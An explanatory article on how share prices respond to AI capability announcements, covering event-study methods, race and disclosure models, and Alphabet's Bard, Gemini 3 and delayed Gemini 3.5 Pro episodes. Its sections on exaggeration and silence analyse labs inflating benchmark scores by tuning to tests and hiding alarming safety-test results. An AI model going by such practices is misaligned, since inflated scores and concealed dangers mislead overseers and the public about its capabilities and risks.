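# How stock markets and investors react to AI capability announcements, and what this does to the race between AI labs

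## What a market reaction is and how it can reach an AI lab

AI companies regularly tell the public what their newest systems can do, and investors trade on the news. Such news is called a capability announcement, and it can be a new model, a score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), a live demonstration, or word that a model will be late. Within minutes, share prices may rise or fall for the company, its rivals, its suppliers, and firms whose products the new system could replace. If the company has no publicly traded shares, the reaction to its own stock comes later, in the price investors pay when it next sells shares privately.

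These moves matter to AI safety because they might encourage harmful behavior, mainly at frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A race incentive is anything that rewards such a lab for getting ahead of its rivals sooner, even if safety suffers. A share price that jumps on every release and drops on every delay could be a race incentive. It could also reward a lab for exaggerating or for keeping quiet about a danger.

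Whether a market reaction affects an AI lab in practice depends on three things that news coverage tends to conflate: whether prices moved, whether the announcement moved them, and whether any lab acted differently as a result. Price data show only the first. Linking the move to the announcement requires a statistical method, and finding out whether a lab changed course requires evidence about the lab.

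### Who is listed, who is private and who owns whom

For most of the period since 2023, two of the most closely watched labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no share price. Alphabet, which owns Google's Gemini models, and Meta, which owns the Llama models, have traded publicly for years. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, listed in June 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

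OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company. In June 2026 it submitted a confidential S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, but left the timing open (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). At the time, investors valued it at $852 billion.

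Several of these companies own stakes in each other. According to Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into stock, raising its total stake to as much as 23.6%. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to chip and cloud companies including Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

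Contracts also tie the companies together. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft, its early backer, $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

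All this makes share prices harder to interpret. Before November 2026, investors who were impressed by a new Claude model could not buy Anthropic shares on the stock exchange, so they traded other companies' shares instead. Even now, a strong Claude release is bad for Google's Gemini business but good for its income from renting computing power to Anthropic and for the value of its Anthropic stake. The change in the stake's value is probably the smaller effect on any given day. At the offer price, the stake was worth about $147 billion, so a 10% rise in Anthropic's share price would add about $15 billion, less than 0.4% of the $4 trillion value of Google's parent company.

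### Measuring a reaction

Researchers usually link a price move to a piece of news with an event study, which compares an asset's return around the news with the return expected without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, a survey that is still a standard introduction, traced the method to a 1933 paper by James Dolley, who looked at 95 stock splits and counted how often the price rose. The modern version dates from the late 1960s.

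The researcher starts by fixing the event and the event window, the days over which to look for a reaction. The window normally takes in the day of the announcement and the day after, because companies often publish news once the market has closed. Next comes the estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, often 120 or 250 days. It stops short of the event itself, since otherwise the reaction would leak into the measure of what is normal. Over those days the researcher fits a straight line by least squares:

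expected return = a + b × market return

Here a is the stock's average daily return when the market is flat, and b is its sensitivity to the market. A stock with b = 1.2 tends to move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. The residual standard deviation, which is the scatter of daily returns around the line, measures the stock's ordinary daily noise.

The abnormal return is the actual return on the event day minus the expected return, which leaves the part that general market movements do not explain. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Researchers test for significance by dividing the abnormal return by the daily noise, which gives a t-value. A t-value beyond about 2 in either direction would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Over a window of several days, the noise grows with the square root of the number of days.

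In a hypothetical case, a lab's parent company announces that its next model will be late. That day its stock falls 4.4% while the market falls 0.5%. The estimation window gave a = 0 and b = 1.2, with daily noise of 1.5%.

- Expected return: 0 + 1.2 × (−0.5%) = −0.6%
- Abnormal return: −4.4% − (−0.6%) = −3.8%
- t-value: −3.8 / 1.5 = about −2.5

If the company was worth $4 trillion the evening before, headlines will report that it lost $176 billion. In the event study, $24 billion of that loss is due to the market and the other $152 billion is abnormal. The $152 billion is only a rough estimate, because with noise of 1.5% a day, the usual 95% range around it runs from about $34 billion to $270 billion.

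The result is also sensitive to the number of days measured. Suppose the next day the stock gains 1.0% and the market gains 0.5%. The expected return is 0.6%, so the abnormal return is +0.4% and the two-day cumulative abnormal return is −3.4%. The noise over two days is 1.5% × √2, or 2.1%, so the t-value shrinks to −1.6 and the finding is no longer significant.

For this reason MacKinlay thought tests on a single event unlikely to be useful and recommended averaging over many. His own demonstration used 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. In the 189 cases where earnings clearly beat analysts' forecasts, the average abnormal return on the day was 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104%, so the average was more than nine standard errors from zero. But those numbers imply daily noise of roughly 1.4% for a single company, so the effect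 would have been indistinguishable from noise in almost any single announcement. The same problem affects most of the famous market reactions to AI news, because they are single events.

### Where the measurement goes wrong

*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) stresses that the right event date is the day the market first learns the news. If the news leaks, that day can come before the press release. In MacKinlay's sample, companies with good news had already gained 1.0% in the twenty days before they reported, about as much as on the day itself. If testers have been describing a model online for a week, its official launch may not move share prices, and a researcher who looks only at launch day will wrongly conclude that investors did not care.

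Prices respond to surprise, which is also harder to measure for AI releases than for earnings. Analysts publish earnings forecasts, but there is no similar consensus on how good a model will be. Without one, a researcher can infer from a fall in the stock that a release was disappointing, then use that disappointment to explain the fall, which is circular.

Confounding news is other news in the same period that could have caused the move. For example, Anthropic's stock rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December 2026, within two weeks of its listing. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) attributes the rise to the stock's inclusion in an MSCI index of large companies and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Only the second is a capability announcement, since funds that track an index have to buy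 whatever joins it, however good the company's models are. The size of the rise does not show how much each cause contributed. The stock had also traded for too few days to provide a useful estimation window. In such cases researchers often set a = 0 and b = 1, which assumes that the new stock moves exactly with the market.

News about one lab also moves its competitors' share prices, and those competitors may be in the index used as the benchmark. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this can make a company's abnormal return look too large or too small. When Intel disclosed a long delay to its next chip technology in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. An industry index containing AMD would therefore have been too high that day, which would have raised Intel's expected return and overstated its abnormal loss.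 When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, also rose. An index containing Eli Lilly would have risen partly on the same news, making Biogen's abnormal gain look too small.

They suggest dropping the affected rivals from the index, using the broad market alone, or looking at prices minute by minute. The broad market is also an imperfect benchmark when the companies are this big. If the $4 trillion company in the example makes up 7% of the market index, its own fall accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.5 points the index lost.

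Choosing cases by their price drops can also mislead, because anyone who looks backwards from a big drop for a cause will usually find one. By the normal curve, a stock with no news at all will show a t-value beyond 2.5 on about three trading days a year. Across twenty AI-related stocks, that makes around sixty days, and AI labs announce things so often that many of those days will have an announcement nearby. It is safer to list the announcements first and then check the prices after all of them, including those that prices didn't react to.

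Even a careful event study only describes how prices moved. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* explains that abnormal returns measure price movements relative to a statistical benchmark, and that interpreting them as the effect of the event requires further assumptions.

### From a price to a decision

A company receives no money when its stock rises, because investors are trading the shares with each other. The price can change what a lab does only by influencing the people who make its decisions. It could do this in five main ways, some of which economists have modeled formally.

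The most direct route is the cost of raising money. A lab with a higher valuation sells a smaller share of itself for each billion dollars it raises, and frontier labs need many billions. Pejic argues that in frontier AI cash often translates directly into better models, and that Anthropic's listing opened a source of capital that OpenAI lacks. He thinks OpenAI is stuck because, if it listed now, the market would probably value it below its last private target of $1.25 trillion, which would bring in less cash and damage its story. This is one commentator's forecast, and OpenAI's management has given its staff a different account. Friar told them in August that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility over when to list. This route probably matters most in the months before a lab has to sell shares, and much less just after it has raised a large sum.

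Labs also pay their staff partly in shares. A fall in the share price therefore reduces employees' pay and makes it easier for rivals to hire them, while news that raises the price benefits them personally. Anthropic's staff could quickly turn some of their gains into cash, because they were allowed to sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

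A lab can also pay for acquisitions with its own shares. If its share price doubles after an impressive release, it can buy a smaller company for half as many shares as before, and the researchers and computing contracts it gains help it make its next advance.

People who worry about a lab going public usually have in mind pressure from shareholders, who can vote out directors or support a rival slate if they dislike a delay. Anthropic's shareholders have little room to do this. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and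 Meta. Large business partners can influence a lab without any votes, however. Lichtenberg reported that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Finally, managers may learn from prices. A stock price combines the opinions of many people with money at stake, some of whom know things the lab does not, such as how customers will respond or what a rival is about to ship. An executive who sees the stock drop on news of a delay may conclude that the delay will hurt the company more than she thought, and hurry the next model. Managers can learn much less from prices about the model itself, including whether it is safe to release, because the lab, unlike investors, has run the tests.

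A price move alone does not show that the market influenced a lab through any of these routes. A stock can fall 4% on news of a delayed model in a year when the lab raises no money, loses no staff and makes no acquisitions, and when its founders control the votes and ignore the share price. To show that the price mattered, one would need a record of the decision, such as a release date that shifted after the fall, a funding round on worse terms, or internal messages that came out in a lawsuit. One would also need some reason to think the lab would not have done the same anyway, since a lab that is losing customers to a faster rival has reason to hurry regardless of its share price.

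## Three models of how prices could reward speed, exaggeration or silence

Theorists have built models in which rivalry or a share price makes people hurry, exaggerate or keep quiet. Three of these models can be applied to AI labs, though all three need some adapting because none combines an AI lab with a stock market. Each predicts what a lab would do if investors were pushing it.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

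In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

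A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth safety × enmity to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

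safety × enmity / μ = 1/n, so safety = μ / (enmity × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A large μ increases it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap between their capabilities. Its payoff is then the leader's safety minus the gap. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is the leader's safety × (1 − enmity). These payoffs are equal when the leader's safety is gap / enmity, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes almost no precautions.

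For μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. If skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

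One extra term brings in the stock market. Suppose investors pay the winner a bonus m on top of the value of success. If they pay only once the AI has proved safe, the effect is the same as raising enmity to (enmity + m) / (1 + m). But share prices move on the day of the announcement, before anyone knows how safe the system is, and people who sell early keep their gains whatever happens later. If the winner gets m regardless, the no-information formula becomes:

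safety = (μ/n − m) / enmity

The timing of the market's reward can matter more than its size. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 20% without a bonus. A bonus of 0.4 that depends on safety raises it to 38%. The same bonus paid on launch day raises it to 100%, because every team drops all its precautions.

If markets affect labs this way, we should expect a lab to shorten its testing or release earlier after a close rival's announcement, especially if the announcement moved prices a lot. If the size of the price move makes no difference, the labs may still be racing, but probably to win customers rather than to please investors.

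### Whether labs should see each other's progress

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can respond to each other as they decide when to stop developing a technology that may destroy both their businesses. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a definite point. If each learns this only after a delay, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. More transparency does not always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

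In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a product, the firm can build a large secret lead before its rival reacts.

Capability announcements could therefore make a race more or less dangerous. They show a leader how close its pursuers are, which in the 2013 model makes it cut safety. But if labs are willing to slow down when others do, announcements also help them check that their rivals are slowing down. This works only if the announcements track what labs have internally, which they don't when a lab announces only its finished products.

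### Recent models with prizes and investors

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes an explicit prize for arriving early. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. A lab that arrives sooner is more likely to win commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed race through the most dangerous period takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then sets the pull of the prize so that the labs choose that speed, which means spending half their computing power on capability research. Changing how much the prize depends on arriving early gives:

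- **Half as much:** the labs spend 8% on research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk.
- **Twice as much:** they spend 95%, the most the model allows, take under 15 months and face an 81% risk.

If all three labs had to follow one common pace, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The gap between 75% and 6% has two causes, the prize and the fact that each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. The prize explains 91% of the gap if Gan removes it before the other cause, and 39% if Gan removes it after. These numbers follow from the scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The prize is commercial leadership, so investors matter here only if they increase the reward for arriving early beyond what customers alone would provide.

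Investors also fund the labs, and the effect of that money on risk is less clear. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A high valuation that lets a lab raise capital cheaply could therefore speed up the race without making it more dangerous, if the lab spends enough of the money on safety.

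Other models address why AI valuations are so high. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), people buy AI shares partly as insurance against AI displacing them. In its calculations, a 1% probability of a singularity, meaning a sudden AI-driven transformation of the economy, is enough to roughly double the price-to-dividend ratio of AI stocks relative to that of other stocks. If that is right, an impressive release could lift AI shares partly because it frightens investors, and a lab would be wrong to take the rise as investors' judgment of its products.

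*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue and firms invest more than the benefit to society justifies. A crash would not necessarily undo that investment. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Caballero argues that temporary optimism can provide the valuations a large build-up of capital needs. An early correction returns the economy to where it was, but if the correction comes late, the capital stays even though valuations fall. Labs would then still have data centers to race with.

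The profit motive can also favor safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on a model bear some of the cost when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. Competition between those companies generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This incentive applies to harms to paying customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties instead, and that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

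### Exaggerating when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers would inflate their company's results even when investors see through it. Many economists had argued that a company could not gain by doing this, because investors would not be fooled. In Stein's model, managers raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's by giving up worthwhile investments that outsiders cannot observe.

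A simpler version, with a benchmark score in place of earnings, shows why. Investors see a signal:

s = ability + e + noise

Here e is the amount by which the lab inflates its score. Investors expect some inflation, ê, so they subtract it and put a weight k on what is left. If the signal is mostly noise, k is near 0, and if it is very reliable, k is near 1. The manager puts a weight w on today's share price, and inflating the score costs her c × e²/2 in wasted effort and neglected work. Leaving out what she cannot affect, her payoff is:

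w × k × (s − ê) − c × e²/2

One more unit of inflation raises the price by k, which is worth wk to her, and costs her ce. She stops when the two are equal:

e = wk/c

The investors' guess ê does not appear in the answer because, however heavily they discount her score, inflating it a little more still raises the price by the same amount.

With w = 0.3, k = 0.8 and c = 1, inflation is 0.24 and its cost is 0.24²/2, or about 0.029. Investors expect the inflation and subtract it, so the price is right on average and the lab gains nothing. But the manager would lose by reporting honestly, because investors would still subtract 0.24 and the price would fall by 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192. That fall would lower her payoff by 0.3 × 0.192, or about 0.058, which is twice what she would save. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, because managers and investors would both be better off with honest reports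 that investors believed, but managers would start to inflate if investors believed them.

The formula also implies that exaggeration should be worst when w or k is high. The weight w is high when a company will soon need to sell shares, faces a takeover or ties its managers' pay to the stock price. A lab is therefore likely to exaggerate more in the months before a funding round or a listing. The weight k is high for benchmarks that investors trust, so labs are likely to inflate their scores more on a respected benchmark than on an obscure one.

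Inflation is most wasteful when it is easy. If c falls from 1 to 0.25, perhaps because the test questions are public and a lab can tune a model to them, inflation rises from 0.24 to 0.96 and total waste also quadruples, to about 0.115.

Stein thought the problem would be milder at start-ups, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. A money manager told him the joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Young AI labs therefore have less reason to inflate their earnings, but they still have reason to exaggerate their capabilities, because investors may use capability claims as the best available evidence of future revenue.

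Companies also adapt to what investors focus on. Aghion and Stein (2008) modeled firms that must choose between emphasizing growth and profit margins while investors shift their attention between the two. A lab whose investors follow benchmark rankings has a similar reason to put its effort into improving its rankings, even if its customers care more about reliability.

Investors already expect some exaggeration, so news that a lab tuned its model to a test should barely move its share price if the tuning was about as extensive as they had assumed. A sharp fall would mean that the lab had exaggerated more than investors expected, or that they now doubt its other claims. A flat price is therefore weak evidence that investors do not care about honesty.

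### Why silence usually looks bad, and when it does not

A lab can also say nothing. Suppose a new model's value to the lab could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The lab knows the value and can prove it at no cost, while investors know only the range.

If every lab stayed silent, investors would price each model at the average, 50. Labs with models worth more than 50 would therefore disclose what those models are worth. Investors would conclude that a silent lab's model was worth between 0 and 50 and price it at 25, so labs with models worth more than 25 would disclose too. This would continue until every lab had something to gain by disclosing, except the one with the worst possible model.

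In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who may hide facts about a product but may not lie about them. He credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman can then report his most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. By the same reasoning, investors who see a launch post with ten benchmark scores should assume that any scores the lab left out are no better than the worst of the ten.

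Companies do keep secrets, however. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explained this by assuming that disclosure has a cost, for example because it helps competitors. Suppose that in the example above, speaking costs a lab 20. A lab whose model is worth 40 then ends up with 20 if it speaks. If every lab below 40 stays silent, investors also value a silent lab at 20, so only labs above 40 gain by speaking. Silence is still bad news on average, but investors can no longer assume that a silent lab has the worst possible model.

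The best AI methods are also the most valuable to copy, so a disclosure cost that rises with the model's value fits them better than a fixed one. Suppose explaining its method costs a lab 60% of its model's value. A lab with a model worth 100 would be left with 40 if it explained its method, but would be valued at 50 if every lab stayed silent. No lab would then disclose its method, and investors would have no reason to think worse of any lab for staying silent.

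This may be why labs publish scores but withhold methods. Investors learn a lot from a score, while competitors learn little about how to match it, so a missing score should lower the share price. Publishing a training method would directly help competitors, so investors should not punish a lab for keeping it secret.

Bad safety results are easier to hide than bad benchmark scores. Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the seller is holding something back, an assumption he called extreme. Investors know which benchmarks are standard and can notice when a lab leaves one out. They usually cannot know whether a lab ran a particular test for dangerous behavior, so a lab with an alarming result looks the same as one that never ran the test. This gives labs a reason to keep such results quiet, or not to run the test at all. If every lab had to run a test and say that it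 had, investors could again infer something from a lab's silence about the result. If a lab omits a safety report that its competitors routinely publish and its price does not react, investors probably either did not expect the report or did not think it affected the lab's value.

The need to raise money also discourages labs from hiding their capabilities. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought people overestimate the chance that labs will keep their strongest models secret, because holding a model back is expensive and labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

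### Evidence on whether markets favor the short term

Stein's model and the launch-day bonus both assume that managers care a lot about today's share price. Caring about today's price need not hurt long projects. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that if a company starts a worthwhile modernization, its share price rises as soon as investors understand the plan, so even a trader who sells next week gains from it. Investors also put high values on young companies that lose money while they develop a product. Michael Jensen, a leading critic of the short-termism argument, used such start-ups as evidence against it.

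Jensen also pointed to a study by McConnell and Muscarella (1985), which found that share prices outside the oil industry tend to rise when companies announce more investment. If markets reward investment, he reasoned, managers who care about the share price have no motive to cut it. Stein replied that prices would rise on these announcements even if managers were underinvesting. Managers who worry too much about current earnings approve only exceptionally good projects, so investors are right to value the company more highly when one is approved. Likewise, a jump in the share price after a new AI model is announced does not show how many slower, less visible projects the lab gave up to build it.

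There is also direct evidence of short-termism. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys which found that companies demand higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justifies, and that they pass up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Respondents may have been making excuses, but studies of what companies did also suggest short-termism.

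*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with similar private ones. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. This is consistent with the role of k in Stein's model. But companies choose whether to list, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of companies that choose to. The private companies are also a poor guide to OpenAI, or to Anthropic before its listing, because closely held companies rarely have to impress new investors, as frontier labs often must.

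*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) provides stronger causal evidence. It found that growth in research and capital spending slowed in quarters when a large part of a chief executive's shares vested, meaning that the executive became free to sell them. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain the slowdown. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans et al., 2018) found that chief executives also released more good news in the months when their shares vested. These findings suggest checking whether AI labs' capability announcements cluster around the dates when executives can sell.

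Attention to prices can also improve managers' decisions, because prices may contain information that managers lack. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012), a survey of this research by Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein, distinguishes between prices that predict a company's value well and prices that provide information managers need. A price that reflects only what managers already know can predict the company's value well without giving them any new information.

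Most of this evidence is about companies that invest too little, which seems an unlikely problem for frontier labs. Stein's model suggests looking instead at which kinds of spending get cut. He expected managers to protect spending that outsiders can easily see, such as a new factory, and to cut spending that they cannot. Investors can see an AI lab's new data center much more easily than an extra month of safety testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that quarterly pressure on listed companies leaves little room for long safety projects. That is plausible, but the studies of listing and vesting measured investment, research budgets and news releases, not safety work.

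## Alphabet: a failed demonstration in 2023 and a late model in 2026

Since 2023 Alphabet has released strong models, botched a demonstration and fallen months behind with a flagship model. Because these events all happened at one company, comparing them avoids many of the differences between labs, but it doesn't remove the effect of Alphabet's growth. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion in early 2023 and more than $4 trillion in July 2026, so the same percentage fall is now a dollar loss about three times as large.

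### Two public errors

On 6 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced a rival chatbot called Bard. Google at first gave access only to 10,000 "trusted testers" and planned a wide release for the end of the month, according to doc.surf's history of the product. In an advertisement, someone asked Bard what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries. Bard wrongly replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

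Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February. ForkLog's *Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a chatbot error* reported that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and closed at $99.37. Geronimo (2023), in *Alphabet loses over $100 billion after Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard makes mistake*, put the drop at 7.7%. The wider market fell about 1%, so for a stock with a market sensitivity of 1.2, the abnormal return was about −6.5%. Even if ordinary daily noise was as high as 2.5%, the t-value is −2.6, so something that day probably did change investors' minds.

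Alphabet's share price might have fallen even without the wrong answer about the telescope. Google also held an event about AI in search on 8 February, and Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, blamed both the wrong answer and an event that "failed to dazzle". Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors feared that Google was losing ground to it. Chatbots are also expensive to run. Reuters calculated that adding ChatGPT-like features to search could cost Google an extra $6 billion by 2024. If investors expected that cost every year and valued Alphabet at twenty times its earnings, it would reduce the company's value by $120 billion before tax, more than the whole loss.

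Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal message board, according to Business Insider India's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023). One wrote that rushing Bard out "in a panic validated the market's fear". Google opened Bard to the public through a waiting list on 21 March, about three weeks later than planned.

The second error came a year later, when users found that the chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse German soldiers of the 1940s. Google paused the feature on 22 February 2024. Alphabet's shares held up that day and the next, then fell about 4.4% on Monday 26 February. An event study of the pause with a two-day window would probably have found no effect, while a study of the Monday would have found a large fall without a clear trigger, since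 criticism of Google had been building all weekend. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said that Monday that the feature should return within a couple of weeks. Google began to restore it only in late August, so the fall in the share price did not lead to a quick fix.

### A strong model arrives on time

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Developers were already excited because the document listing its benchmark scores had leaked early that morning (Fortune, 2025). A week later, Alphabet's shares had risen 11% over five days and almost 19% over a month (Fortune, 2025). Over the same five days, AMD's shares had fallen more than 13% and Oracle's more than 10%. Both companies depend heavily on business from OpenAI. Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 4% since the release.

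This is consistent with investors concluding that Google was overtaking OpenAI, but other news could also have moved the shares. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway had disclosed a stake in Alphabet on 14 November, and by 25 November there were reports that Meta might buy Google's AI chips, news that would also have helped Alphabet and hurt Nvidia and AMD. Alphabet's shares had already gained 38% between July and September, before Gemini 3, helped by an antitrust ruling that spared Google the harshest penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s AI Strength Fuels Biggest Quarterly Jump Since 2005* (2025).

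### The late model of July 2026

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google presented Gemini 3.5 and promised the flagship version, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but did not release it that month. On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. Outlook Business reported that Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after the news. They closed down 4.4% at $354.64, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). Alphabet lost about $190 billion in market value, almost twice the Bard loss in dollars but little more than half of it as a percentage.

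Google was delaying the model to improve it, especially at writing software, where it had fallen short of the company's expectations. A spokesperson said Google was testing it with partners and the US government. The reports did not give safety as the reason for the delay, so the fall in the share price is poor evidence of how investors would treat a lab that held back a finished model because it was dangerous. Investors expect lower sales from a weak model regardless of when it is released, but they might even expect higher sales if they learned that a model was too capable to release yet.

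That same Thursday, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong and cheap competitor, which gave Alphabet's investors another reason to sell. It is therefore uncertain whether the delay caused the whole 4.4% fall, and daily closing prices cannot separate the effects of the two announcements.

Investors also knew part of the bad news already, since anyone could see on 1 July that the model had not shipped. The missed deadline alone does not seem to have bothered them much. StockStory, which writes up the stock's big moves, mentioned none between 29 June and 16 July. The shares had gained 5% on 29 June, when Alphabet joined the Dow Jones index and tensions between the US and Iran eased. On 16 July investors learned how long the delay was likely to be and that the reason for it concerned quality.

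A larger fall followed a week later. On 22 July Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had grown 82%, above the 64% analysts expected, and raised its planned capital spending for the year by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The next day the shares fell 7.1%. Benzinga's *Alphabet Lost $294 Billion in One Brutal Day* called it the largest one-day loss of value in the company's history. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) thought investors would no longer tolerate lavish spending on AI just because revenue kept rising. The Gemini delay probably contributed, because heavy spending is harder to defend when the models are behind. Reuters' *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings* (2026) had listed both worries the day before the results, along with the loss of senior researchers and competition from Chinese models.

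### A capable model with restricted access

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first of its next generation of models, on 30 September 2026. It gave the model first to a small group of cybersecurity specialists through its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced the program four weeks earlier as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners. Businesses, developers and subscribers would have to wait until Google had added more safeguards.

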